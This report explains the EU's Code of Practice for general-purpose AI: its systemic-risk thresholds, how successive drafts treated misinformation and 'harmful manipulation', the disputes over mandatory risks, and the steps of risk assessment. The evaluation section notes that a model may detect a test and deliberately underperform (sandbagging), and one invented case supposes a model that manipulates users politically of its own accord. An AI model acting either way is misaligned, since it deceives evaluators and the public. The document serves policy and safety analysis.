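# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: what providers undertake to assess and report about systemic risks, including misinformation

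## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and how the Code was written

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ("the Code") is a voluntary document that describes how developers of AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the work.

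One of the Code's three chapters covers systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. That chapter sets out what a developer should do if its model might mislead or manipulate the public on a large scale.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is the trained core of products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires generality, meaning that the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build it into many different products. Models used only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until they reach the market. The Act calls the finished product an "AI system", and the model is one component of it. The duties described below fall on the model's provider, which is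 the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

Whether a model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) reported that the indicative threshold is 10²³ arithmetic operations during training, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text.

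Only a few of these models fall under the rules on systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model.

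The definition's list of harms is broad, and harm to "society as a whole" could include damage to elections or public debate, though the definition mentions neither. The words "high-impact capabilities" narrow the definition, because the Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harm that any cheap, older model could cause just as easily is hard to fit under that wording, however common it is.

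False content is an awkward case for this definition. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive, or to gain from deceiving. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date because its training data are out of date, that is unintended misinformation. If a campaign group uses the same model to write thousands of posts with the wrong date, hoping to keep its opponents' supporters at home, that is disinformation. A developer would assess the first risk by measuring how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use, and the second by measuring how much the model helps someone who sets out to deceive. The Code's first draft explicitly named misinformation, while the final text uses the term "harmful manipulation".

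### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

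Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. A chip that performed a million billion of these every second would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵, while ten thousand such chips working together would need about twelve days.

The Act's preamble explains why the rules count the computation used to train a model (European Commission, *Recital 111*). When the Act came into force, this amount was one of the relevant approximations for what a model could do, and the full range of a model's capabilities might become clear only after release. A developer can, however, add up the computation beforehand. The total includes pre-training (the long first phase of learning from very large amounts of data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic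 training data.

The compute threshold is a rough proxy and becomes less accurate over time. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models of the day, while the threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation, a very capable model can stay below the threshold. As training budgets grow, models well behind the leaders also exceed it. The same recital calls for adjustment over time, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

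The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. Article 52, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the condition, or once it becomes known that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds these arguments too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

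In practice, the rules apply to few companies. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that "a handful" of companies were developing such models.

### Four duties and an instruction to write a code

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

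Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act left them as they were, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows:

- **Evaluate the model.** The provider must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and the provider has to document what they did.
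- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks.** The duty covers risks at EU level and their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use. It therefore starts before the public has access to anything.
- **Report serious incidents.** The provider must keep track of them and tell the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.
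- **Keep the model secure.** The model and the physical infrastructure behind it need an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties are binding but very brief. Article 55 does not list systemic risks, name any tests, or set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A company trying to comply in good faith would still have to guess whether it needed to evaluate, for example, a model's ability to write persuasive falsehoods.

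Article 56 leaves that work to codes of practice. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate them and, together with the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. On systemic risk, a code should identify the type, nature and sources of the risks, and set out how to assess, manage and document them in proportion to their severity and probability. It should state its objectives clearly and contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". A key performance indicator, or KPI, measures whether a company has done what it promised. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, adds that codes should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks, so the Code's drafters had to propose which harms to include.

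Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list.

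### Who wrote the Code, and when

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people took part in the first plenary meeting, held online on 30 September. They came from AI companies, industry associations, civil society, academia and rightsholders' groups. Member states sent representatives, and public bodies from outside the EU attended as observers.

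The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the drafts, and the participants commented on them. The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, according to Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing that risk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the one on reducing it by technical means, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on reducing it through company governance.

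Besides giving providers seats in the plenary, the Commission invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, because it considered them the Code's main addressees. This gave the companies being regulated more direct access to the drafters than other participants had. But the Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops with everyone in the plenary, and for the last round the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

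| Stage | Date | Structure of the text | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | closed September 2024 | none yet | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Measures and Sub-Measures, most KPIs still to come | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Commitments and Measures, with sample KPIs | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 Commitments with Measures, no KPIs | comments closed 30 March 2025 |
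| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 12 Commitments with Measures, in three chapters | |

The drafting moved quickly. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the opening text, and participants had two weeks to comment on it. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) presented the next version on 19 December, and participants had until 15 January to respond. The response counts show that several hundred participants met these deadlines, but not what they asked for or whose requests the chairs accepted.

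The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The chairs missed it by almost ten weeks, and the final text appeared about three weeks before the duties began to apply. No public draft came out in the four months between the third draft and the final text, during which the number of Commitments on safety and security fell from 16 to 10.

### Commitments, Measures and chapters

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) presented *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a sketch. They described a hierarchy of Measures, Sub-Measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), and suggested attaching many KPIs to the provisions on severe risks. They also listed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments on false content online, among the documents that had informed them. The chairs had dropped the KPIs by the third draft. They wrote that they had sharpened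 the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. The Act provides for KPIs only "as appropriate", so the chairs were free to leave them out.

The final Code consists of Commitments, which are general promises, and Measures, which are the specific steps that fulfil them. In Commitment 1 of the safety chapter, for example, signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", a standing document on how the company manages systemic risks. Four Measures cover creating the Framework, putting it into practice, updating it and giving the AI Office access to it.

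Some Measures are exact, such as the requirement to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of its confirmation, but others leave a great deal to judgement. Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios of how each systemic risk could come about, with an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail. A KPI might have set a figure, but without one the AI Office and the company have to agree on what "appropriate" means for a given model. For doubtful cases, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every Commitment and Measure to be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

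The Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one Commitment each, correspond to the duties in Article 53, and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. Only the Safety and Security chapter is about systemic risk, and it concerns only the small group of providers under Article 55. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, presents the chapter's ten Commitments together. Commitments 1 to 5 cover two of the four legal duties, evaluating the model and assessing and reducing its risks, and include a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Commitment 6 covers the duty on security, and Commitment 9 the duty on serious incidents. The other three deal with reports to the AI Office, responsibility inside the company, and record-keeping.

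The chapter applies to AI models, not to AI systems. This is awkward for false content, because people encounter a model's output in a chatbot, a search engine or a social media feed, often through another company's product. Samwald and colleagues partly address this in the chapter's opening recitals, where signatories recognise that they should take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others may build the model and the computing power available when it runs.

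## How each draft described misinformation, and what the final text covers

Recital 110, in the preamble to the AI Act, gives examples of systemic risks from general-purpose models. They include negative effects on democratic processes, the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", and the facilitation of disinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights. The recital also lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and harmful bias.

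A recital helps courts and companies interpret a law but creates no duties. Recital 110 doesn't settle when false content meets the binding condition in Article 3(65), that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. On a broad reading, a risk qualifies whenever an advanced model can contribute to it, which plainly includes misinformation. A narrow reading covers only risks that weaker models could not cause, which excludes much everyday misinformation. The drafts of the Code moved from the broad reading towards the narrow one, and the final text moved partly back towards the broad one.

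### The wording of the four texts

Every version of the Code lists risks that all signatories with a covered model must assess. Each also lists sources of risk, which are features of a model or its surroundings that could lead to harm.

| Text | Mandatory risk closest to misinformation | Other risks mentioned | Unintended falsehood among the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Persuasion and manipulation", including large-scale disinformation or misinformation | Effects on democratic processes, which signatories may add | "Confabulation" |
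| Second draft, December 2024 | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", including election interference and coordinated campaigns | Harmful content and effects on democratic processes, which signatories commit to considering | Tendency to "hallucinate" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "Harmful manipulation" of people's behaviour, with significant harm on a large scale | False content and democratic processes, "for potential consideration" | Tendency to "hallucinate" |
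| Final text, July 2025 | "Harmful manipulation" of behaviour or beliefs, which could undermine democratic processes | False content and democratic processes, as examples that signatories must draw upon | Tendency to "hallucinate" or to produce misinformation |

Measure 6.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had the widest wording. Signatories would treat "large-scale disinformation or misinformation" as a systemic risk where it endangered democratic values and human rights. The draft's examples were election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Homogenisation could happen without anyone lying or saying anything false, for example if millions of people asked the same few models and got the same simplified answers. The phrase about democratic values closely follows recital 110, but the recital mentions only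 disinformation, and the draft added misinformation. Measure 6.2 listed intent as one dimension of a risk, with "unintentional" as a possible value, so a company could hardly have argued that the draft excluded honest mistakes.

Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced both words in the list of risks with "large-scale, harmful manipulation", which it tied to high-impact capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion. Its examples were large-scale election interference and sophisticated, coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour. These examples point to deliberate acts, since someone has to coordinate a campaign. The draft dropped media trust and homogenised knowledge altogether. In their note on the changes, the drafters explain how they selected the risks but don't mention misinformation.

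The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined harmful manipulation only in terms of behaviour. A model posed this risk if it could distort people's behaviour so that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this caused or was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The definition no longer mentioned elections or democracy, although it did mention large-scale fraud. Suppose a campaign convinced five million people that officials had rigged an election, but all of them went on to vote as they would have anyway. It is doubtful that the third draft covered such a campaign, because it would have changed beliefs without changing an identifiable decision.

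The third draft was stricter than any other version in how it treated doubtful cases. Its guide for these cases drew on the Commission's guidelines on the manipulative techniques that the AI Act bans. It treated the risk as present unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable a product to use such techniques. The intentions of the company behind the product did not matter.

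In the final text, Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. They specifically mention long exchanges between a person and a model, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. They also acknowledge that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes.

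The definition therefore covers beliefs again, and the rigged-election campaign would fall under it. A provider doesn't have to find that large-scale harm is likely before the risk counts, because the definition depends on whom the manipulation targets. But the guide for doubtful cases is gone, along with its explicit statement that intentions are irrelevant, and the new word "strategic" suggests that someone or something is pursuing an aim.

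### Where unintended falsehood went

All four versions mention a model's tendency to make things up, which the first draft called "confabulation" and the later ones described with the word "hallucinate". Both terms mean that a model produces a false statement that looks well founded, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. In every version this tendency is a source of risk. The final chapter's glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or combined with others.

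The word "misinformation" returns in the final text. Appendix 1.3.2 lists model tendencies that could be sources of systemic risk, and the fourth is a tendency "to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". Lack of reliability has its own entry nearby, and the next part of the appendix adds the number of people who use the model. Together these entries describe fairly well what could cause accidental misinformation on a large scale.

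Signatories use the sources on the list to analyse risks they are already considering. A provider assessing harmful manipulation, for example, should ask whether a propagandist could exploit the model's tendency to invent convincing statistics. But the list does not oblige a provider to treat a high rate of factual errors as a systemic risk in its own right.

Accidental falsehood could come under the Code in a second way. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four that every signatory must assess. They start from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which match the harms in the Act's definition. The appendix then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, and "false content", a phrase that does not depend on intent.

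Signatories next examine the nature and sources of each risk on their list and decide which ones are systemic. Under Appendix 1.2, a systemic risk must meet all three conditions in the Act's definition, including the one about high-impact capabilities. Other characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and growth with the number of users, are only contributing factors. A provider must therefore assess false content in this way, but it can end the assessment if it concludes that the risk fails the capability condition. If it decides the risk is systemic, the risk goes through the same analysis as the four mandatory risks.

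### The selection criteria, and the idea of moving the list

Only the second draft set out in full how the drafters chose the mandatory risks. Some criteria came from the Act's definition and others from the nature of the harm, for example whether a small group could cause a great deal of it. The rest were practical. The drafters asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether existing work had shown that it could be assessed, and whether it was "assessable at the level of model providers". To meet this last criterion, assessment methods had to exist or be within reasonable reach, and the model's provider had to be able to assess the risk meaningfully. The drafters accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it.

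This criterion probably explains some of what the second draft left out. A provider can test how persuasive its model is, but it cannot easily find out whether the model is lowering trust in the media, because that trust also depends on newspapers, politicians, social media platforms and other companies' models. Homogenised knowledge is similarly hard to assess, because no single provider can see what people learn from all models combined.

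The criterion is a poor explanation for dropping misinformation as a whole. Factual errors are among the easier things to measure in a model, because a provider can ask it 1,000 questions about voting procedures and count the wrong answers. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities explains the omission better, since much weaker models also get polling dates wrong.

The third draft removed the practical criteria, on the grounds that they might change and might depend on individual signatories' circumstances, and the final text has no equivalent. A provider therefore cannot exclude false content from its assessment just because the risk is hard to measure, and has to rely on the legal definition instead.

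The AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. In a note inside the second draft, it said that the notion of systemic risk applies to all providers, including those that do not sign, and needs a uniform interpretation. It suggested that the selection criteria and the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". If the list is in a voluntary code, a company that hasn't signed could defend a shorter list of its own, whereas guidelines would address all providers. The list stayed in the Code, in Appendix 1. However, signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so guidelines could still affect how they read the words "false content".

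### The dispute over which risks are mandatory

The third draft caused the sharpest dispute. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, described how disinformation had dropped out between versions and published a letter of protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that the draft made "entirely voluntary" what the Act requires, and called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. One of their worries was that a provider might adopt extreme political positions and use its model to distort European elections.

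Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Meyer that he thought there was pressure from the United States. The Trump administration had openly attacked European technology rules, and American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying. Both make his suspicion plausible, but neither shows why the drafters changed this list.

"Entirely voluntary" was a slight exaggeration. Under Measure II.3.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories "shall additionally select" other systemic risks if they could reasonably foresee them and the risks were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' note described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which a company could have cited to justify skipping them.

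In the same notes, the drafters explained that they had narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that the risks they had removed were serious but better addressed by the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest digital gatekeepers. They also wanted to avoid fixing too small a set of risks while so much was uncertain. After the lawmakers' letter, Marietje Schaake, a working group chair, told Meyer that she looked forward to engaging with all stakeholders on the final version. The Commission reserved its position until that version was ready.

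The most detailed reply to these reasons is the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The digital rights organisation argued that a model already had to cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and that the drafters had added a second condition by requiring each risk to stem from the model's most advanced capabilities. It thought crossing the threshold should be enough, because a model of that size is likely to underlie many products and will multiply even familiar harms. It also pointed out that providers would have to report breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents without being required to look for the risk beforehand.

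The drafters have the stronger argument on the wording of the law, because the capability condition in Article 3(65) applies to the risk as well as to the model, and recital 110 cannot remove that condition. But the legislators named false content in the recital as an example of a systemic risk, so it is hard to believe they meant to exclude it as a category.

The organisation also disputed the factual premise. It cited research showing that larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is evidence that the risk of discrimination can grow with a model's scale, but it doesn't show that the risk from false content does too. A risk can also grow with capability without being specific to it, and the final text treats such growth only as a contributing characteristic.

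Its argument about the gaps between the other laws is stronger. Many products that use a powerful model fall outside the AI Act's stricter rules for AI systems, because the Act classifies products separately from models. The Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover a company that only develops models. The Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of risks to fundamental rights. A popular chatbot could therefore accidentally give wrong answers about an election without any of these laws clearly requiring its developer to study the problem in advance.

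The Center for Democracy & Technology added that being on the mandatory list mattered a great deal, because the third draft required providers to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the listed risks, and outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. A joint letter from civil society groups, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) also published, warned that the draft would make a poor model for future technical standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for informational purposes. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) argued that a provider should address the risk of manipulation if someone could reasonably use its model to manipulate people, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

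Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models and datasets, criticized the first draft's list of systemic risks in *EU AI Act* (2024). It described large-scale persuasion and manipulation as too dependent on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce meaningfully in the model alone. Whether a message persuades depends on who sends it, who reads it and through which channel. The company thought the list copied the priorities of a few large developers, whose safety policies already covered the same subjects. It considered unintentional harm from careless commercial use on a massive scale more likely, and complained that the draft almost entirely missed this danger.

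Three months later, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that there was no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in misinformation on platforms. It also warned that developers would decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, even though their commercial interests could conflict with public health. The third draft tied manipulation to the Commission's guidelines on banned practices, so developers had less freedom than this suggests. The final text removed that link, so the criticism is more apt now than when the company wrote it.

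Thin evidence alone is not a reason to take a risk off the list, because companies that sign the Code undertake to investigate, with no presumption about what they will find. Cost is a harder problem. Hugging Face argued that without a scientific consensus on method, a small developer cannot prove its diligence, while a large one can afford to produce results that look relevant. It suggested moving harmful manipulation to the optional list, at least until the first review of the Code after two years.

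Hugging Face also disputed how many developers the rules would reach. The drafters expected 5 to 15 companies, but the company replied that small teams were increasingly matching the best models, often by building on open ones. If that is right, making an expensive risk assessment mandatory could discourage the developers whose models are easiest for outsiders to inspect.

### Reactions to the final wording

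The final text changed the structure that the lawmakers had attacked by turning the contents of the optional list, including false content, into examples that signatories must draw upon. The mandatory list still has four entries, and the capability condition still applies to everything outside it. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the text as a "compromise" and a first level of protection, but worried about how companies would apply it.

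The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) was more critical. The organisation welcomed the references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation as a starting point, but found them too vague to guide a company. It proposed a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase from the DSA, and wanted the Code to name specific threats: synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, invented news about candidates or voting procedures, and forged election records. It also complained that only 11% of participants in the drafting process represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry.

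The European Partnership for Democracy wrote that risks to democracy appear only in the definition of harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 also lists democratic processes among its examples. The complaint about vagueness still holds. A provider that reads "democratic processes" in a list of more than a dozen examples can't tell which threats to look for, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

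### Four invented cases

Suppose a chatbot tells 300,000 people that an election is on Monday when it is on Sunday, because its training data contain an old timetable. This is not harmful manipulation under the final definition, because nobody is pursuing a strategy or has chosen the users as targets. The third draft's glossary described deception as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", so a persistent error might count as deception. But deception is only one of the means listed in the final definition, which also requires strategic distortion.

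The provider would have to consider the problem under Measure 2.1, since it involves both false content and a democratic process. It would probably decide that the risk is not systemic, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. However, the most capable models are the ones that attract enough users and trust for one error to affect a national vote. The Code's text supports the provider's decision, because it counts the number of users only as a contributing characteristic. The provider would have had to assess the risk under the first draft, which named large-scale misinformation.

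A foreign intelligence service might use a model to write 50,000 posts in six languages, each adapted to the reader's job and worries, to keep one party's supporters at home on election day. The final definition would clearly cover this, because the service has a strategy, targets a large population and uses personalised persuasion. The definition covers "enabling" manipulation, so it applies even though the plan is the service's and the model only helps.

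The provider still has to assess the risk if an older model could have written the posts equally well, because harmful manipulation is on the mandatory list. It may then find that its own model adds little to the risk. The provider also sees only part of the operation, since the posts spread through fake accounts and recommendation algorithms, which platform law covers. Signatories have nevertheless discussed such scenarios with the Commission. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* recorded that their joint taskforce considered manipulation through chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content.

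The operator of a popular companion app might instruct its chatbot to bring up politics now and then and nudge users towards one candidate. This would closely fit the definition, because the operator has an aim, the users form a large group, and the influence builds up over many conversations without their noticing. The only real uncertainty is whether the group is large enough, since the Code gives no figure for a "large population". An app with four million users would surely qualify, but one with 4,000 might not.

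The answer is less certain if the model acquired the habit in training, without anyone instructing it. The third draft expressly included a model's own propensity to manipulate. The final definition does not, although Appendix 1.3.2 lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk. A model that adjusts its arguments to each user and keeps pushing towards the same candidate is arguably acting strategically, whatever the cause. Signatories have agreed to interpret doubtful passages in light of the chapter's purpose, so the definition is better read as covering this case too. It would be much harder to argue that it covers a mild political slant that appears equally in every answer.

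**A false rumour repeated without intent.** A false rumour spreads online that a candidate has withdrawn from the race. Thousands of people who believe it ask a model to summarise, translate or rewrite the story for friends, and the model repeats it as fact. Neither the users nor the provider mean to deceive anyone, so this is misinformation, not harmful manipulation. As with the polling date, the provider must consider it as false content but can probably set it aside, because an ordinary translation program would pass on the same rumour. The first draft's wording would have covered this case if it happened on a large enough scale.

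Repeating the rumour would, however, fall within harmful manipulation if a rival campaign had invented it and planted it on hundreds of websites so that models would pick it up. The model's answers might be word for word the same, and its users just as innocent, but the answers would now be furthering a strategy to distort what a large population believes. A provider looking only at its model's output could not tell the two situations apart, so to assess the mandatory risk properly it would have to study how easily its model repeats false stories, whether planted or not.

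## The steps for assessing and accepting a systemic risk

The final Safety and Security chapter describes risk assessment as a cycle. A provider identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Samwald and colleagues require a full cycle before a model goes on the market, and another whenever the provider has reason to believe its earlier justification no longer holds. The provider can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

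| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | Five broad types of risk, past incidents, information from the AI Office | The four mandatory risks, plus any others the provider finds to be systemic |
| Write scenarios (2.2) | The list of risks | Descriptions of how each risk could lead to harm |
| Gather background information (3.1) | Research, incident records, market analysis, interviews | Evidence that applies to many models and guides the tests |
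| Evaluate the model (3.2) | The model, the scenarios, the background information | Test results |
| Model and estimate the risk (3.3, 3.4) | All of the above | Pathways to harm, with their probability and severity |
| Judge acceptability (4.1) | The estimates, the provider's criteria, a safety margin | A finding on each risk and on the overall risk |
| Decide whether to proceed (4.2) | The finding | Permission to continue, or a restriction |
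| Add safeguards (5.1) | A finding that a risk is not acceptable | A safer model and a new round of assessment |
| Monitor after release (3.5) | Evidence of how people use the model | Material for the next round |

Between full cycles, providers run lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points". They define these points themselves, for example by the amount of computation used in training or the number of people with access, and justify the choice in their Framework. The second draft was more specific, suggesting that providers assess a model in training at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, a measure that reflects better training methods as well as more computation.

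### From a list of risks to an estimate

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot model that it expects 20 million Europeans to use. Its list of systemic risks must include harmful manipulation, which is one of the four mandatory risks. When looking for others, the company must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. If the AI Office warned providers that chatbots were spreading false voting dates, the company could not ignore the warning just because its own tests had found nothing.

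Next, the company writes scenarios for each risk. For harmful manipulation, these could include the intelligence service's mass-produced posts and the companion app's long conversations from the invented cases above. The choice of scenarios affects the later steps, because testers must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in each one. A company that writes scenarios only about mass-produced posts may never test what its model can do in a long conversation.

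The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as reviewing literature and incident databases, studying competitors' models, and interviewing experts or members of the public. The company might learn how past election campaigns spread falsehoods and which voters were most vulnerable. It can then design its tests around tactics people have actually used.

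The tests must examine the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and its effects on people. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour the company did not expect. Suitable methods include sets of questions, simulations, adversarial testing (often called red-teaming) and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

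A test can easily underestimate a model. The testers may write poor prompts, or the model may detect the test and deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). The chapter therefore requires state-of-the-art "elicitation" (technical work to bring out the model's full abilities). Where appropriate, testers get access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators normally have to run tests too.

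Test results alone do not show how likely harm is. For the intelligence service's campaign to succeed, the model has to write persuasive messages, the service needs accounts to post them, platforms have to miss the operation, and enough voters have to read the posts and change their plans. Risk modelling sets out this chain of events. Risk estimation then gives it a probability and a severity, in numbers, such as a percentage and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" and "critical".

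Providers will probably estimate the risk of manipulation in words more often than in numbers. It is very hard to estimate the probability that one campaign will change an election result, and a precise figure could overstate what is known. But verbal estimates are hard to compare, because two companies may mean different things by "moderate".

### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision to proceed

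The company must judge whether a risk is acceptable using criteria set out in advance in its Framework. For each of the four mandatory risks, these criteria must include risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, although they can also include its propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

The chatbot company might define three tiers for manipulation. A model in the first tier would be about as persuasive as an ordinary campaign volunteer, and one in the second would match a professional. A model in the third would be clearly more persuasive than professionals, even over long personal conversations. If tests placed the new model in the second tier, it would not have reached the third. These tiers are invented, and real ones would also need a test that could tell them apart.

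The rule about an unreached tier means that the company always has a higher level to watch for, but it doesn't determine whether that level or the ones below it are acceptable. The company decides this separately, and has to explain how its use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. It could, for example, accept a second-tier model only with strong safeguards. If a later model reached the third tier, the company would have to define a fourth and, as with every update to the Framework, record what changed and why.

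For risks outside the mandatory list, a provider can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This exception suits unintended misinformation, because a more capable model may make fewer factual errors, and tiers that rise with capability could rank a more accurate model as riskier. If the provider found false content to be a systemic risk, it could instead set a maximum rate of wrong answers to questions about voting. Harmful manipulation is on the mandatory list, so the provider must use measurable tiers for it, even if researchers disagree about how to measure persuasion.

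The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed something, or people get around the safeguards. Suppose the company has decided that third-tier manipulation is unacceptable, and its testers, after a month of work, place the model just below that tier. A propagandist with a year to experiment might get the model to reach the third tier, so the result is too close to the limit. The chapter sets no minimum size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk.

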